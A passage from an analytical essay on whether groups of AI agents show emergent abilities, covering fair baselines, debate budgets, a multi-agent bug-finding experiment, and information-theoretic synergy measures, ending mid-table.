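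The reasoning models behaved this way much more often, even when the researchers controlled for text length. DeepSeek-R1 was 35 percentage points more likely than its chat counterpart to ask and answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to change perspective. Gemini identified five voices in the reasoning on one chemistry problem, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions.

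Identifying voices is partly a matter of interpretation. Kim and colleagues tested Gemini on transcripts of 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers closely tracked the true numbers, and it matched words to the right speaker 82% of the time with two speakers and 69% with four. But the debates had real speakers, whereas there is no independent record of how many voices a model's chain of thought contains.

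The researchers also tested whether the conversational style improves the answers. In a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, they found an internal feature that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversation. When they strengthened this feature, the model's accuracy on arithmetic puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Strengthening randomly chosen features helped much less. But strengthening this feature also made the model check its work more often, so the improvement may not have come from an exchange between voices. When the researchers pushed the feature in the opposite direction, all four types of conversational behaviour became rarer, but accuracy fell only from 27.1% to 23.8%, so the model kept most of its original ability with less conversation.

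The training experiments provide better evidence that conversation is useful. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. It still began to question itself and raise objections, and by the 120th training step Gemini could distinguish two personas in its output that referred to themselves as "we". In another experiment, some models first studied worked solutions written as dialogues, and others studied monologue solutions to the same problems. After 40 steps of further training, the dialogue group reached about 38% accuracy and the monologue group 28%. With a different small model, the dialogue group reached 40% and the monologue group 18% after 150 steps. These were tiny models on simple tasks, so the effect may differ in size in current systems.

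### Counting agents

Kim and colleagues do not take sides on whether a chain of thought is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imagining a discussion. The difference matters to Moen because the argument against group agents assumes that a person does not contain smaller agents with their own aims. Moen imagines Linda, who wants to keep consuming as much as she does and so denies that emissions cause global warming. On Moen's account, Linda is one person misrepresenting her own beliefs, with no smaller agents inside her outvoting one another. By that standard, the voices in a reasoning model are not separate agents either, because the training rewards only the final answer and no voice would gain by misleading another.

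Other ways of counting give different answers. One could count each underlying model as an agent, or each conversation that has its own running text:

| Set-up | Agents, counting models | Agents, counting conversations |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought with two voices | 1 | 1 |
| Five copies of a model in a debate | 1 | 5 |
| A GPT model and a Claude model sharing data | 2 | 2 |
| One AI Village agent over 400 actions | 1 | 10 |

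(The last row gives ten because the Village's software starts a fresh session after every 40 actions.)

A claim of emergence can depend on what counts as a member, as it does for a model that uses Lean. The two voices can have a group ability only if they count as members. Measurements of synergy also depend on what counts as a part, and so does patchwork AGI, the hypothesis that general intelligence will first appear in a network of narrower agents.

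For experiments, a practical rule is to count two agents as separate if a researcher can block the messages between them without changing either one. By this rule, five copies in a debate are separate agents, and so are the GPT and Claude models. The voices in a chain of thought are not, because each voice is part of the text from which the same model produces its next word. In the Village, the rule oddly counts one long-lived agent as a series of short-lived ones that leave each other notes. A researcher could delete those notes to test how much of the agent's ability depends on them.

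## Comparing a group fairly with its members

Once researchers have decided who counts as a member, they can ask whether the group does anything its members could not. The answer depends on what they compare the group with. A team of AI agents usually writes far more than one agent answering once, and its members may hold different facts or tools, so the team can win for reasons that have nothing to do with exchange. Each of these comparisons removes one such reason:

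| Compare the group with | If the group does better, this rules out |
|---|---|
| its average member | that a member picked at random would have done as well |
| its best member | that one strong member could have answered everything |
| a budget-matched baseline | that extra text, attempts or time explain the gain |
| one agent with all the group's information and tools | that bringing the facts and tools together was enough |
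| the same group with its communication cut | that the members' separate work explains the gain |
| the same group with one member removed or replaced | that this member was unnecessary |

### The assembly bonus effect

Psychologists studying groups of people encountered most of these problems first. A group shows Collins and Guetzkow's assembly bonus effect only if it outperforms both its best member and any combination of its members' separate efforts. This is a stricter test than what the psychologist James Larson later called strong synergy, which only requires the group to outperform its best member.

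In 1989 Michaelsen, Watson and Black reported seemingly overwhelming evidence for the effect. Students took a course test alone and then immediately again in groups, with both scores counting towards their grades. Of 222 groups, 215 outscored their best member.

Psychologists then debated the result in *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?* (Tindale, Larson and colleagues, 1992). Using computer simulations, Tindale and Larson concluded that Michaelsen's groups had very probably not shown an assembly bonus effect and had performed about as well as ordinary laboratory groups.

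Comparing a group's total score with its best member's can be misleading. Suppose one student knows the answers to questions 1 to 7 of a ten-question test, and another knows the answers to questions 4 to 10. Each scores 7 alone. If whoever knows the answer always persuades the other, they score 10 together, three points more than either alone, even though at least one of them already knew each answer. Tindale and Larson therefore compared the groups, question by question, with a rule called "truth wins", under which a group is right whenever at least one member is. The groups never did as well as they would have under this rule.

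Michaelsen and three colleagues replied that the simulations were incorrect and the new data too limited, but Tindale and Larson stood by their position. Stasson and Bradshaw (1995), in *Explanations of Individual-Group Performance Differences*, later found the same pattern, in which groups beat their best member on total score but often did worse than that member on single questions. They attributed the higher totals partly to members filling gaps in each other's knowledge.

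Another weakness of the 1989 design is that the groups were seeing the questions for the second time. A fairer test would also have let the best member retake the test alone. Still, it takes skill to get the right answer from whichever member has it, and that skill may well depend on discussion. Testing this would have required groups whose members could not talk.

An experiment at the University of Illinois came closer to a fair comparison. According to Scientific American's *Better Than Individuals*, 760 students solved complex letter and word problems alone or in groups of two to five. Groups of three, four and five did better than even the brightest of the same number of people working separately. Pairs did only as well as two people working separately.

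### What the oracle score limits

The oracle score is the share of problems on which at least one member was right. No method that chooses among the members' first answers can score higher, because it can only be right when one of those answers is. For the three independent voters who are each right 70% of the time, the oracle score is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, while a majority vote gets 78.4%. A perfect judge of the three answers would therefore score about 19 points higher than the vote.

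Groups can fall far short of this ceiling. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of a small language model, Ministral-3-8B, debate hard arithmetic problems. At least one copy had the right answer 53.0% of the time, but the team's vote was right only 20.7% of the time.

No one could use the oracle as a method, because it requires the answer key. A group that scores below it may still have gained a lot from talking. Guessing also inflates the oracle score on multiple-choice tests. If five members each guess independently among four options, at least one will be right 76% of the time.

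Discussion can lift a group above the ceiling, because members can reach an answer that none of them started with. Clément, Krause and colleagues (2013), in *Collective Cognition in Humans*, played a noisy station or airport announcement to 21 groups of students, nearly all of eight people. Each student wrote down what they heard, then the group had four minutes to agree on one version. The groups averaged 29 errors per 100 words, fewer than their best member's 37 but well above the 16 possible by combining the best parts of the separate answers (the oracle). Of the 375 words the groups agreed on, only 6 were in no member's own answer, though a few of those were correct.

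The Wason selection task, a classic logic puzzle, gives a stronger example. People have to say which of four cards they must turn over to test an "if-then" rule. *Due deference to denialism* reports that about 10% choose correctly alone, but about 70% do after exchanging reasons in a group. If each person has an independent 10% chance, a group of five will include someone with the right answer only 41% of the time, and it would take twelve people to reach 70%. Discussion in a small group therefore seems to do more than spread an answer that somebody already had. But it also gives people longer to think, so a proper control would give people working alone the same amount of time.

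### Which best member?

"The best member" can mean the one with the highest total or whichever member is right on each question, and the choice can change the conclusion. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four different models from Anthropic and OpenAI discuss 100 problems from each of five benchmarks. They report that teams underperformed their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%. But these figures use the oracle score, which in effect picks a new best member for every problem. Compared with the best single model, the gap mostly shrinks to very little:

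| Benchmark | Team | Best single model | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

Each benchmark had only 100 problems, so a difference of one or two points could easily be chance. The teams did not beat their best model on any benchmark, but they were clearly worse only on MATH-500.

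The researchers also told some teams which member had the most expertise on each problem. These teams beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, where they scored 36%. This comparison is unfair to the best model because the hint was based on how each model had done on that same problem. Anyone given the hint could have used the named model's answer without any discussion.

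Luck can distort this comparison in the other direction. Suppose five agents each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly on a 100-question test. The top scorer will get about 75 right on average. A group that scores 73 would then appear to have done worse than its best member, even though every member's expected score is only 70. Researchers can avoid this by picking the best member on one set of questions and comparing it with the group on another.

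### Matching the budget

A group and a lone agent can never have exactly the same resources. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six that researchers should record: tokens used for thinking, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent attempts, and tool use. Matching one can unbalance another. For example, ten agents working at once may finish sooner than one agent that writes the same total number of tokens. Researchers should therefore choose what to match before they see the results.

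The group and the baseline do not have to use exactly the same resources, but the direction of any difference matters. If a group beats a baseline that used at least as many resources, it has a gain over that baseline. If a baseline does as well as the group with no more resources, the resources the group used can explain any gain it has. If a group beats a baseline that used fewer resources, the result supports neither conclusion.

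Reading counts towards the budget too. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest messages before answering again. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's calculation, the debate uses as many tokens as this number of separate answers:

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the length of an answer divided by the combined length of the answer and its prompt. Five agents debating for three rounds produce 15 answers. If prompts and answers are equally long, r is one half, and reading one another's answers adds the equivalent of another 20. The fair comparison is therefore with 35 independent answers.

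Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine published studies and found 123 cases where a group beat a single answer and the study also included a baseline that combined several independent answers. In 53 of these cases, the group did no better than that baseline. Six of the nine studies were already sceptical of group gains, so the proportion may be lower in the literature as a whole. One agent thinking for longer can also outperform a group on an equal budget, as *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found for questions that take several steps.

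A mixed group should be compared with its strongest member working alone on the group's whole budget. That member should be free to use the budget well, whether by thinking longer, trying several times or checking its own work. A separate baseline should give the same budget to the original mix of members and combine their answers without letting them communicate. Otherwise, a gain from having different models could be mistaken for a gain from letting them talk.

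### Cutting the messages and pooling the facts

It is hard to remove messages between agents without changing anything else, because an agent that receives a message also gets a longer prompt and another chance to think. Bertalanič and Fortuna separated these effects by running three versions of the same team of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The agents read one another's solutions over three rounds in the first version, reread only their own in the second, and read solutions to unrelated problems in the third.

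On 1,017 hard arithmetic problems, a single agent answering once got 25.6% right and the debating team got 58.8%. Agents that only reread their own work got 61.0%, and those that read about unrelated problems got 63.2%. The improvement over the single agent came from having more agents and more rounds, and reading messages about the same problem added nothing. Without the last two comparisons, the improvement would have looked like a large gain from discussion. Each team consisted of identical copies of a small model, so the result is weak evidence about mixed groups, but the same controls would work for them.

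A real difference in accuracy between groups that talk and groups that don't can still be misleading. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small Llama model a hidden profile, a task in which the facts everyone shares favour the wrong option. The agents chose among four candidates, and each agent held two of the facts that pointed to the right one. With about the same number of tokens, agents that debated were right 18.2% of the time, and agents that voted without talking were right 1.0% of the time. About 79% of the agents' first answers named the same wrong candidate, and a vote among many such answers will nearly always pick that candidate.

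Debating probably did little more than make the agents less likely to stick with the wrong answer, although the 17-point difference alone suggests that they shared their private facts. Two further comparisons count against that explanation. A single copy with all the facts was right 92.5% of the time, using about a thirtieth of the tokens. When the debaters received messages about other problems instead, they scored 24.8%, about what they would have got by guessing, though this version used 48% more tokens than the real debate, so the match was not exact. All five agents mentioned all their private facts in only 6% of cases.

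A group can still be useful when a single agent with all the facts outperforms it, because in practice the facts may be too long or too private to give to one agent. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), single agents with all the facts solved nearly every hidden profile, while groups of four solved about 85% with the best model and 17% to 36% with the others. The single agents' scores show that the facts were sufficient and that the groups had trouble sharing or using them.

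### Removing or replacing a member

Removing a member from a group can show whether the group needs it, but also removes that member's share of the budget, so replacing the member is usually better. In a mixed group, the most informative substitute is often a copy of another member, because the group stays the same size and loses only the difference between the two. For the GPT and Claude models that found the simpler rule for Knuth's puzzle, this would mean running a pair of GPT models and, separately, a pair of Claude models, each with the same time and human help as the mixed group.

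Pappu and colleagues made this kind of swap in survival exercises where one agent knew the expert answers. They built teams from four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, four of GPT-4o-mini, or two of each. All three kinds of team scored worse than the expert, so mixing the models didn't cause the shortfall or remove it. In another test, they turned one member into a saboteur with the worst possible ranking, and the teams' scores barely changed. This resistance to sabotage fits the finding that the teams gave too little weight to any single member, including an expert.

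Removing members one at a time can miss a group's dependence on two members that can do the same job. A group with two good proof checkers may do just as well after losing one of them but fail after losing both.

### Forty-five agents searching for software flaws

A large experiment by Anthropic, published in August 2026, shows how much a conclusion can depend on these comparisons. Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects, giving them the same prompt, separate virtual machines and a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's reports, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and valid. All 45 ran on the same model, so they could differ only in what they learned and did during the experiment. Anthropic compared this swarm with independent agents assigned to particular sections of each project's core code.

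With Claude Mythos Preview, the results were:

| | Swarm | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws in core code per million tokens | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

The swarm found nearly 13 times as many flaws, but it used more than four times as many tokens. Since it found them at a roughly constant rate, it would have had about 64 after 6.5 million tokens. This is still three times as many as the independent agents found, so the larger budget explains much of the difference but not all of it. (The count covers tokens "sampled", which normally means text the models wrote and not the forum posts they read.)

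About half of the swarm's flaws were outside the core code, where the independent agents had not been told to look. Counting only flaws in the core, Anthropic judges that the two approaches used a comparable number of tokens per flaw. Even if all 27 million of the swarm's tokens are counted toward the core flaws, it used about 200,000 per flaw, compared with 310,000 for the independent agents. This could be a modest advantage, but the independent agents found only 21 flaws, so chance could account for much of it. The swarm's clearest advantage therefore came from being free to search outside the core, and the independent agents could have been given that freedom too.

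The swarm found 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, which is over half, though Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary. The independent agents added nine flaws that the swarm missed. To know whether nine is a lot, one would need to see how much two runs of the same method overlap.

Comparing the swarm with its best member would show very little, because the swarm's total includes everything its members find. If 45 agents look in different places, together they will almost certainly find more than any one of them, even if they never communicate. For the same reason, the oracle score for a search is the number of different flaws that the agents find separately. A better comparison would be with one agent working through all 27 million tokens with its own notes, but Anthropic reports no such run. Anthropic did replace every member with Claude Opus 4.8, and that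 swarm found 41 flaws. The choice of model evidently mattered a great deal, though the two swarms may not have used the same number of tokens.

Anthropic also reports that agents in the swarm built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and it expects such coordination to overtake uncoordinated search. The forum may have made this possible, but the experiment changed both the forum and the agents' freedom to roam. To separate their effects, Anthropic could run 45 agents with the same prompt, budget and freedom but no forum. Without a forum, copies of one model might search the same places. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of their project the same name. If a simple list dividing all the code among the agents worked as well as the forum, the agents' conversation would have served mainly to prevent duplicated work.

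## Measuring synergy with information theory

Riedl and Rosas propose a test based on how information about an outcome is spread among a group's members. The comparisons so far have all set a group's score against another score. Riedl and Rosas write that "a system's behavior is emergent only if it carries synergistic information" about outcomes that matter for the task. Synergy here means information about an outcome that is available only from several sources together.

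### Mutual information

The unit of information is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If an outcome Y can turn out in several ways with probabilities p, its uncertainty H(Y) is the sum of −p log₂ p over those ways. Learning something related to Y, call it X, usually leaves less uncertainty. The average reduction is the mutual information between them:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

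where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once X is known. A witness who always reports a coin toss correctly provides 1 bit about it. One who is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits, and one who guesses provides nothing.

A witness who always lies also provides 1 bit, because anyone who knows the witness always lies can reverse the report. Mutual information measures how well an ideal observer could predict Y from X, regardless of whether X is right.

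### Two sources

With two witnesses, the total I(X₁, X₂; Y) doesn't reveal who contributed what. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed splitting it into four parts, a method they called partial information decomposition. Redundant information (Red) is what each source carries on its own. Each source may also have unique information (Un₁ and Un₂), which the other lacks. The rest is synergistic (Syn). The parts have to satisfy three equations:

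I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁

I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Researchers can calculate the left-hand sides from data, but that gives three equations for four unknowns. They need one more rule, and usually choose one for redundancy. The minimum rule sets it to the smaller of the two single-source amounts:

Red = min{I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y)}

Williams and Beer's own rule is slightly finer. It takes the smaller amount separately for each possible outcome and then averages. The two rules agree on these three cases, all built from fair bits:

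| Y is | From X₁ alone | From X₂ alone | From both | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a copy of one bit that both sources hold | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if two independent bits differ (exclusive-or) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 if two independent bits are both 1 (AND) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the first case, either source gives the whole answer. In the second, X₁ alone leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, but both bits together determine Y exactly.

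In the AND case, Y is 1 a quarter of the time, so its uncertainty is 0.81 bits, and seeing both sources removes all of it. Half the time X₁ is 0 and Y must be 0, and the other half X₁ is 1 and Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Seeing only X₁ leaves an average uncertainty of 0.5 bits, so X₁ alone provides 0.31 bits, as does X₂. The minimum rule counts all 0.31 bits as redundant, which leaves no unique information and 0.50 bits of synergy.

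### The rules disagree

The 0.50 figure depends heavily on the minimum rule. The two bits are independent, so it is debatable whether they carry the "same" 0.31 bits. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) compares several rules, which give values from 0.19 to 0.50 for the synergy in AND. Riedl and Rosas work through another definition, in which synergy is the most information that anyone could disclose about Y without revealing anything about either source separately. For AND, the best such disclosure is whether the two bits differ, which gives 0.31 bits of information about Y.

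The rules do agree on one quantity. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives

Red − Syn = I(X₁; Y) + I(X₂; Y) − I(X₁, X₂; Y)

and the right-hand side contains no disputed terms. For AND it is −0.19, so synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.19 bits under every rule. If no part may be negative, 0.19 is also the least synergy there can be.

This identity fixes the difference between synergy and redundancy, so a rule that raises the estimate of redundancy raises the estimate of synergy by the same amount. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, is therefore mistaken to reason that the minimum rule gives conservative estimates of synergy because it tends to overestimate redundancy. Van Santen and colleagues prove that the minimum rule gives the largest synergy of any decomposition without negative parts. In one set of simulations, where two sources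 contributed additively (on the log-odds scale) to a yes-or-no outcome, the minimum rule gave noticeable synergy in 86% of cases, including 46% in which synergy did not exceed redundancy.

Suppose that Y consists of two independent bits and each source holds one of them. The natural description is that each source provides one bit of unique information. The minimum rule instead gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy, although the sources share nothing. Some theorists therefore require that two sources' redundancy about the pair they form equal the mutual information between them, which is zero here. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proves that once there are three sources, no decomposition can meet this requirement, satisfy Williams and Beer's basic axioms and keep every part non-negative. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026), a review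 of the many proposed rules, maps which desirable properties can hold together, and the conflicts among them make a single correct rule unlikely.

### Three tests of emergence over time

In a working group, the sources are the members' current actions and the outcome comes later. Riedl and Rosas set out three tests for this setting.

The pair test takes two agents at a time and measures how much synergistic information their current states carry about their joint future. Researchers run it on every pair and take the median. The test requires no assumption about what the group as a whole is doing, but it can't detect synergy that needs three or more agents.

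The unique-information test starts from a feature V of the whole group, such as the average of the members' guesses. V is emergent if it carries information about the group's future that no individual member carries. Riedl and Rosas consider this the most rigorous test, but it requires the full statistics of everything the members do, which researchers can rarely collect.

The practical score is a cheaper substitute. It takes how well V predicts its own future and subtracts how well each member predicts it:

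Ψ = I(V now; V later) − [I(X₁ now; V later) + … + I(Xₙ now; V later)]

If Ψ is positive, the whole predicts more than its parts do when their contributions are added up.

A toy group passes all three tests. Two agents each hold a bit. At every step both bits take new random values, but whether they match stays the same. Neither bit alone predicts anything about the next two, but together they predict whether the next two will match, which is 1 bit of pure synergy. If V is whether the bits match, its current value predicts its next value perfectly and neither agent's bit alone predicts it at all, so Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

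In a larger group of ten agents, each agent has a private bit and a copy of a shared bit that never changes. The private bits change at random, except that their parity (whether the number of 1s is even or odd) stays the same. Let V be the shared bit together with the parity. V predicts 2 bits of its own future, but each agent can predict the shared bit, so the score subtracts that bit ten times, giving Ψ = 2 − 10 = −8. The parity still carries a full bit of synergy, but subtracting the redundant bit ten times outweighs it. A negative score is therefore inconclusive, as Riedl and Rosas acknowledge. The pair test also fails here, because determining the parity requires all ten private bits.

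### Ten agents guess a number

Riedl applied the pair test and the practical score to groups of language models playing a guessing game that Goldstone and colleagues had developed for people. Each of ten agents names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents never see one another's guesses and do not know the size of the group. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

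The game is harder to win when agents think alike. If the target is 87 and ten agents all halve the remaining range in the same way, they soon learn that 8 each is too low (80) and 9 each is too high (90), and they can alternate between the two forever. To win, seven of them must say 9 and three must say 8, but nobody assigns these roles. In 7,150 preliminary games with 3 to 15 agents, each additional member lowered the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the randomness of the model's word choice from zero to the normal level increased the odds by about half.

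All ten agents in the main experiment were copies of GPT-4.1, so any differences between them were thin. Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- Plain: the prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range.
- Persona: each agent also received a short biography, such as that of a Serbian quantum computing engineer in Berlin.
- Theory of mind: each agent received a biography and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. (Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another agent knows, wants or will do.)

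Riedl sorted each agent's distance from an equal share of the target into two categories, high and low. V was the group's total error, and the tests used a lag of one round.

Estimates of mutual information from short records come out too high, so even unrelated agents can seem to share information. Riedl therefore compared each group's record with scrambled versions of it. One version swapped guesses among the agents within a round, which destroys any stable roles. Another shuffled short blocks of rounds, which breaks up coordination that develops over time. Riedl counted synergy as evidence only when it exceeded the level in the scrambled records.

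Both tests found some synergy. On the pair test, about 32% of groups individually showed significant synergy, compared with about 5% expected by chance. On the practical score, only 3.5% of groups passed at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce, so the evidence from this score comes from small effects pooled over hundreds of groups. The pooled effect was significant in all three conditions, though only modestly so with the theory-of-mind prompt.

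The synergy did not mean that the agents were working towards the target together, so Riedl also measured how well the current guesses of three agents jointly predicted the group's next error. In the plain and persona conditions, the guesses predicted the error no better than in the scrambled records. With the theory-of-mind prompt, they predicted it far better. Agents given that prompt also developed the most stable individual habits, with some consistently guessing higher than others. However, adding a third agent to the best-predicting pair barely improved the prediction, so the groups' coordination came mostly from overlapping information about the common goal.

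The prompts made no significant difference to how often the groups won. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but the combination did (p = 0.014), and Riedl estimates that each increased the benefit of the other by 27%. Plausibly, redundancy reflects agreement on the goal, synergy reflects different contributions to it, and a group needs both. Because winning groups stop playing early, which would distort the comparison, Riedl used only the first ten rounds and applied a statistical correction for the 23% of games that had ended by then. Riedl also tested whether the theory-of-mind prompt helped groups win by raising their synergy. The estimated effect was positive but fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

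### How firm are the results?

Riedl reran the pair test with three categories of guess instead of two and with two ways of removing patterns that need no coordination. One removed each agent's steady drift over time. The other removed whatever simulated agents would do if each simply halved its range. The table gives the p-values, where a low value means that chance alone would rarely produce so much apparent synergy:

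| What was removed | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Simulated range-halving | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The two rows support opposite conclusions about which prompt creates synergy. Riedl regards range-halving, the second row, as the stricter control and concludes that only the theory-of-mind groups show synergy beyond what uncoordinated agents would produce. That preference is reasonable, since range-halving is exactly what the prompt recommends, but the conclusion depends on it.

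Riedl also tested groups built from four other models. The pair test found synergy with all four when the groups were pooled, but the practical score found it with only two, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3. Qwen3, a reasoning model, had trouble playing the game. Its agents worked out that 8 was too low and 9 too high, reread the instructions, considered what the others were doing, and then repeated the same reasoning. Riedl had to add a line to the prompt telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it. Theory-of-mind prompting did not always produce the most wins. Gemini 2.0 Flash won 60% of its games in the plain condition, 75% with personas and 71% with the theory-of-mind prompt.

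The whole study rests on a single task, chosen because it rewards complementary behaviour. Riedl says so, and calls for work on other tasks.

### Synergy without a group ability

In this game, it would be hard for a group to beat a lone agent, and Riedl did not set out to show that one could. An agent allowed to name the total directly could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range. The ten agents find the game difficult because the rules split one easy choice among them. The group shows no gain over its best member, so its synergy describes only how the agents cope with the split.

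Groups can show synergy even when they rarely win. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, won between 5.5% and 14% of their games, depending on the prompt. Riedl still found significant synergy with the pair test when pooling these groups.

Synergy also doesn't require any exchange. If the two witnesses who each report a coin toss correctly 90% of the time make independent errors, one provides 0.53 bits and the two together provide 0.74. Under the minimum rule they therefore have 0.21 bits of synergy, though they have never met. Anyone who collects their reports can use that information, but this is plain aggregation, which the working definition excludes. Other rules give the witnesses no synergy, but there is no such dispute about exclusive-or. If two people each hold one of the bits, the synergy exists whether or not they ever speak.

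Riedl says synergy is necessary for a team to outperform a single agent, but whether this holds depends on the rule used to calculate synergy. If two agents each know a different one of two unrelated facts, together they can answer a question that requires both, which neither can answer alone. The pair has one bit of synergy about the two facts under the minimum rule, but none under rules that treat each fact as unique to its holder, even though it outperforms its members in either case.

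Riedl and Rosas use the phrase "only if", which makes synergy a necessary condition for emergence, so finding synergy would not be enough to show emergence. Yet when they discuss people working with AI, they write that the criterion requires only that synergy be above zero, which treats it as sufficient. The claim that synergy is necessary is easier to defend than the claim that it is sufficient.

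### Choosing the parts, target and timescale

A claim of synergy also depends on what researchers measure. If the target is the sum of two independent bits, the bits have at least half a bit of synergy about it under every rule that avoids negative parts, because of how addition works. Riedl's target, the group's error, is also a sum. Riedl guards against this problem by predicting a later round and comparing the result with scrambled records, but a study without those precautions could mistake synergy that comes from addition for teamwork.

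The timescale can matter as much. *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014) describes a system of two linked processes, X and Y. Their most recent states give more synergistic than redundant information about X's next state. If an observer uses their entire histories instead, the excess synergy disappears.

Synergy is also a poor guide to how strongly the parts affect one another. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) studied random walkers, particles that move at random, with an adjustable pull between them. Under the minimum rule, synergy fell as the pull grew stronger. The paper concludes that this kind of synergy measures how well the parts complement each other more than whether a mechanism joins them. Van Santen and colleagues similarly argue that data can show how the sources and the outcome vary together,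 but that researchers need further assumptions, such as the absence of a hidden common cause, to claim that two sources act jointly on an outcome.

Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory does not specify the parts, target, timescale or redundancy rule. They want researchers to choose these on theoretical grounds, report the choices and repeat the analysis with at least one alternative. They also ask for a second redundancy rule, from a different family, that could give a different result. Riedl's study used two rules, Williams and Beer's and the minimum rule, but both tend to give high values for synergy, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The undisputed difference between redundancy and synergy would be a better check, and van Santen and colleagues recommend it as the cautious basis for claims of synergy.

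Riedl and Rosas seem to overstate an advantage of their criterion when they claim that, unlike the sudden jumps in single models, it does not depend on how performance is scored. Researchers still have to choose the outcome and sort it into categories, and Riedl's p-values for the theory-of-mind groups changed considerably with the number of categories and the choice of control.

### Too many parts

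With more than two sources, the decomposition grows very quickly, because information can now be redundant between one agent and a pair, or between two overlapping pairs, and so on. Van Santen and colleagues give the numbers:

| Sources | Parts to calculate | Equations available |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 5 | 7,579 | 31 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 | 63 |

Riedl and Rosas call the full calculation intractable for six or more sources, so it can't be used for Riedl's groups of ten, let alone for the AI Village.

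They list several ways around this: calculating only the parts of interest, using a simplified decomposition, analysing small subsets such as pairs and averaging the results, or computing a single number for the balance between synergy and redundancy. Each method loses some information. Analysing pairs would miss an outcome that depends on whether three agents' bits add up to an odd number, since no two of the bits reveal anything about it. The single number can be zero either because there is no synergy or because large amounts of synergy and redundancy cancel out.

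Riedl and Rosas see the decomposition mainly as a vocabulary to be used alongside simpler measures. It makes clear what each measure captures, and in particular whether it confuses synergy with redundancy. This is their most persuasive defence against the objection that simpler measures would be enough, because redundancy and synergy call for different designs. A group whose members duplicate one another's information can lose a member safely, while a group that relies on synergy may fail when one member drops out.

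This claim is more modest than saying that synergy is the criterion of emergence, and showing an ability still requires experiments that change something. Riedl and Rosas agree that measuring synergy in records of behaviour does not show what caused it. In the best example they cite, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues disabled attention heads, the components that let a model relate one word to another, inside single models. Disabling the heads that had shown the most synergy harmed performance on complex tasks much more than disabling the redundant ones. Riedl's experiment randomised the prompts, so it can show that prompts change how agents coordinate. A closer equivalent to disabling heads would be to replace the pair of agents with the most synergy and see whether the group loses more games than when any other pair is replaced.

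## Joining knowledge and skills held by different agents

The simplest way for a group to gain an ability is to pool knowledge and skills that a task requires and that no single member has in full. A translator who knows no law and a lawyer who reads no Japanese can work out together what a Japanese contract requires. This is division of labour, but it still counts as an emergent ability if the result depends on what the two tell each other.

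### Working out what a group can reach

Rules of the form "if a and b are both present, c becomes available" make this idea exact. If an agent starts with a set A of things it has, the closure of A, written cl(A), consists of A and everything the agent can reach by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. Two agents with starting sets A and B have a conjunctive ability to reach a goal if the goal is in cl(A ∪ B), the closure of their combined sets, but in neither cl(A) nor cl(B).

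Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, illustrates closures with a trip to Paris. Without some optional extras, the rules are:

1. An understood request yields flight options, hotel options and a visa check.
2. A customer profile, flight options and hotel options together yield the best price.
3. The best price and the visa check together yield a flight booking.
4. The best price yields a hotel booking.
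5. The two bookings together yield an itinerary.

Suppose that one agent can understand the customer's request and another holds the customer's profile:

| Step | First agent alone | Second agent alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | request | profile | request, profile |
| 1 | flight options, hotel options, visa check | nothing new | flight options, hotel options, visa check |
| 2 | nothing new | | best price |
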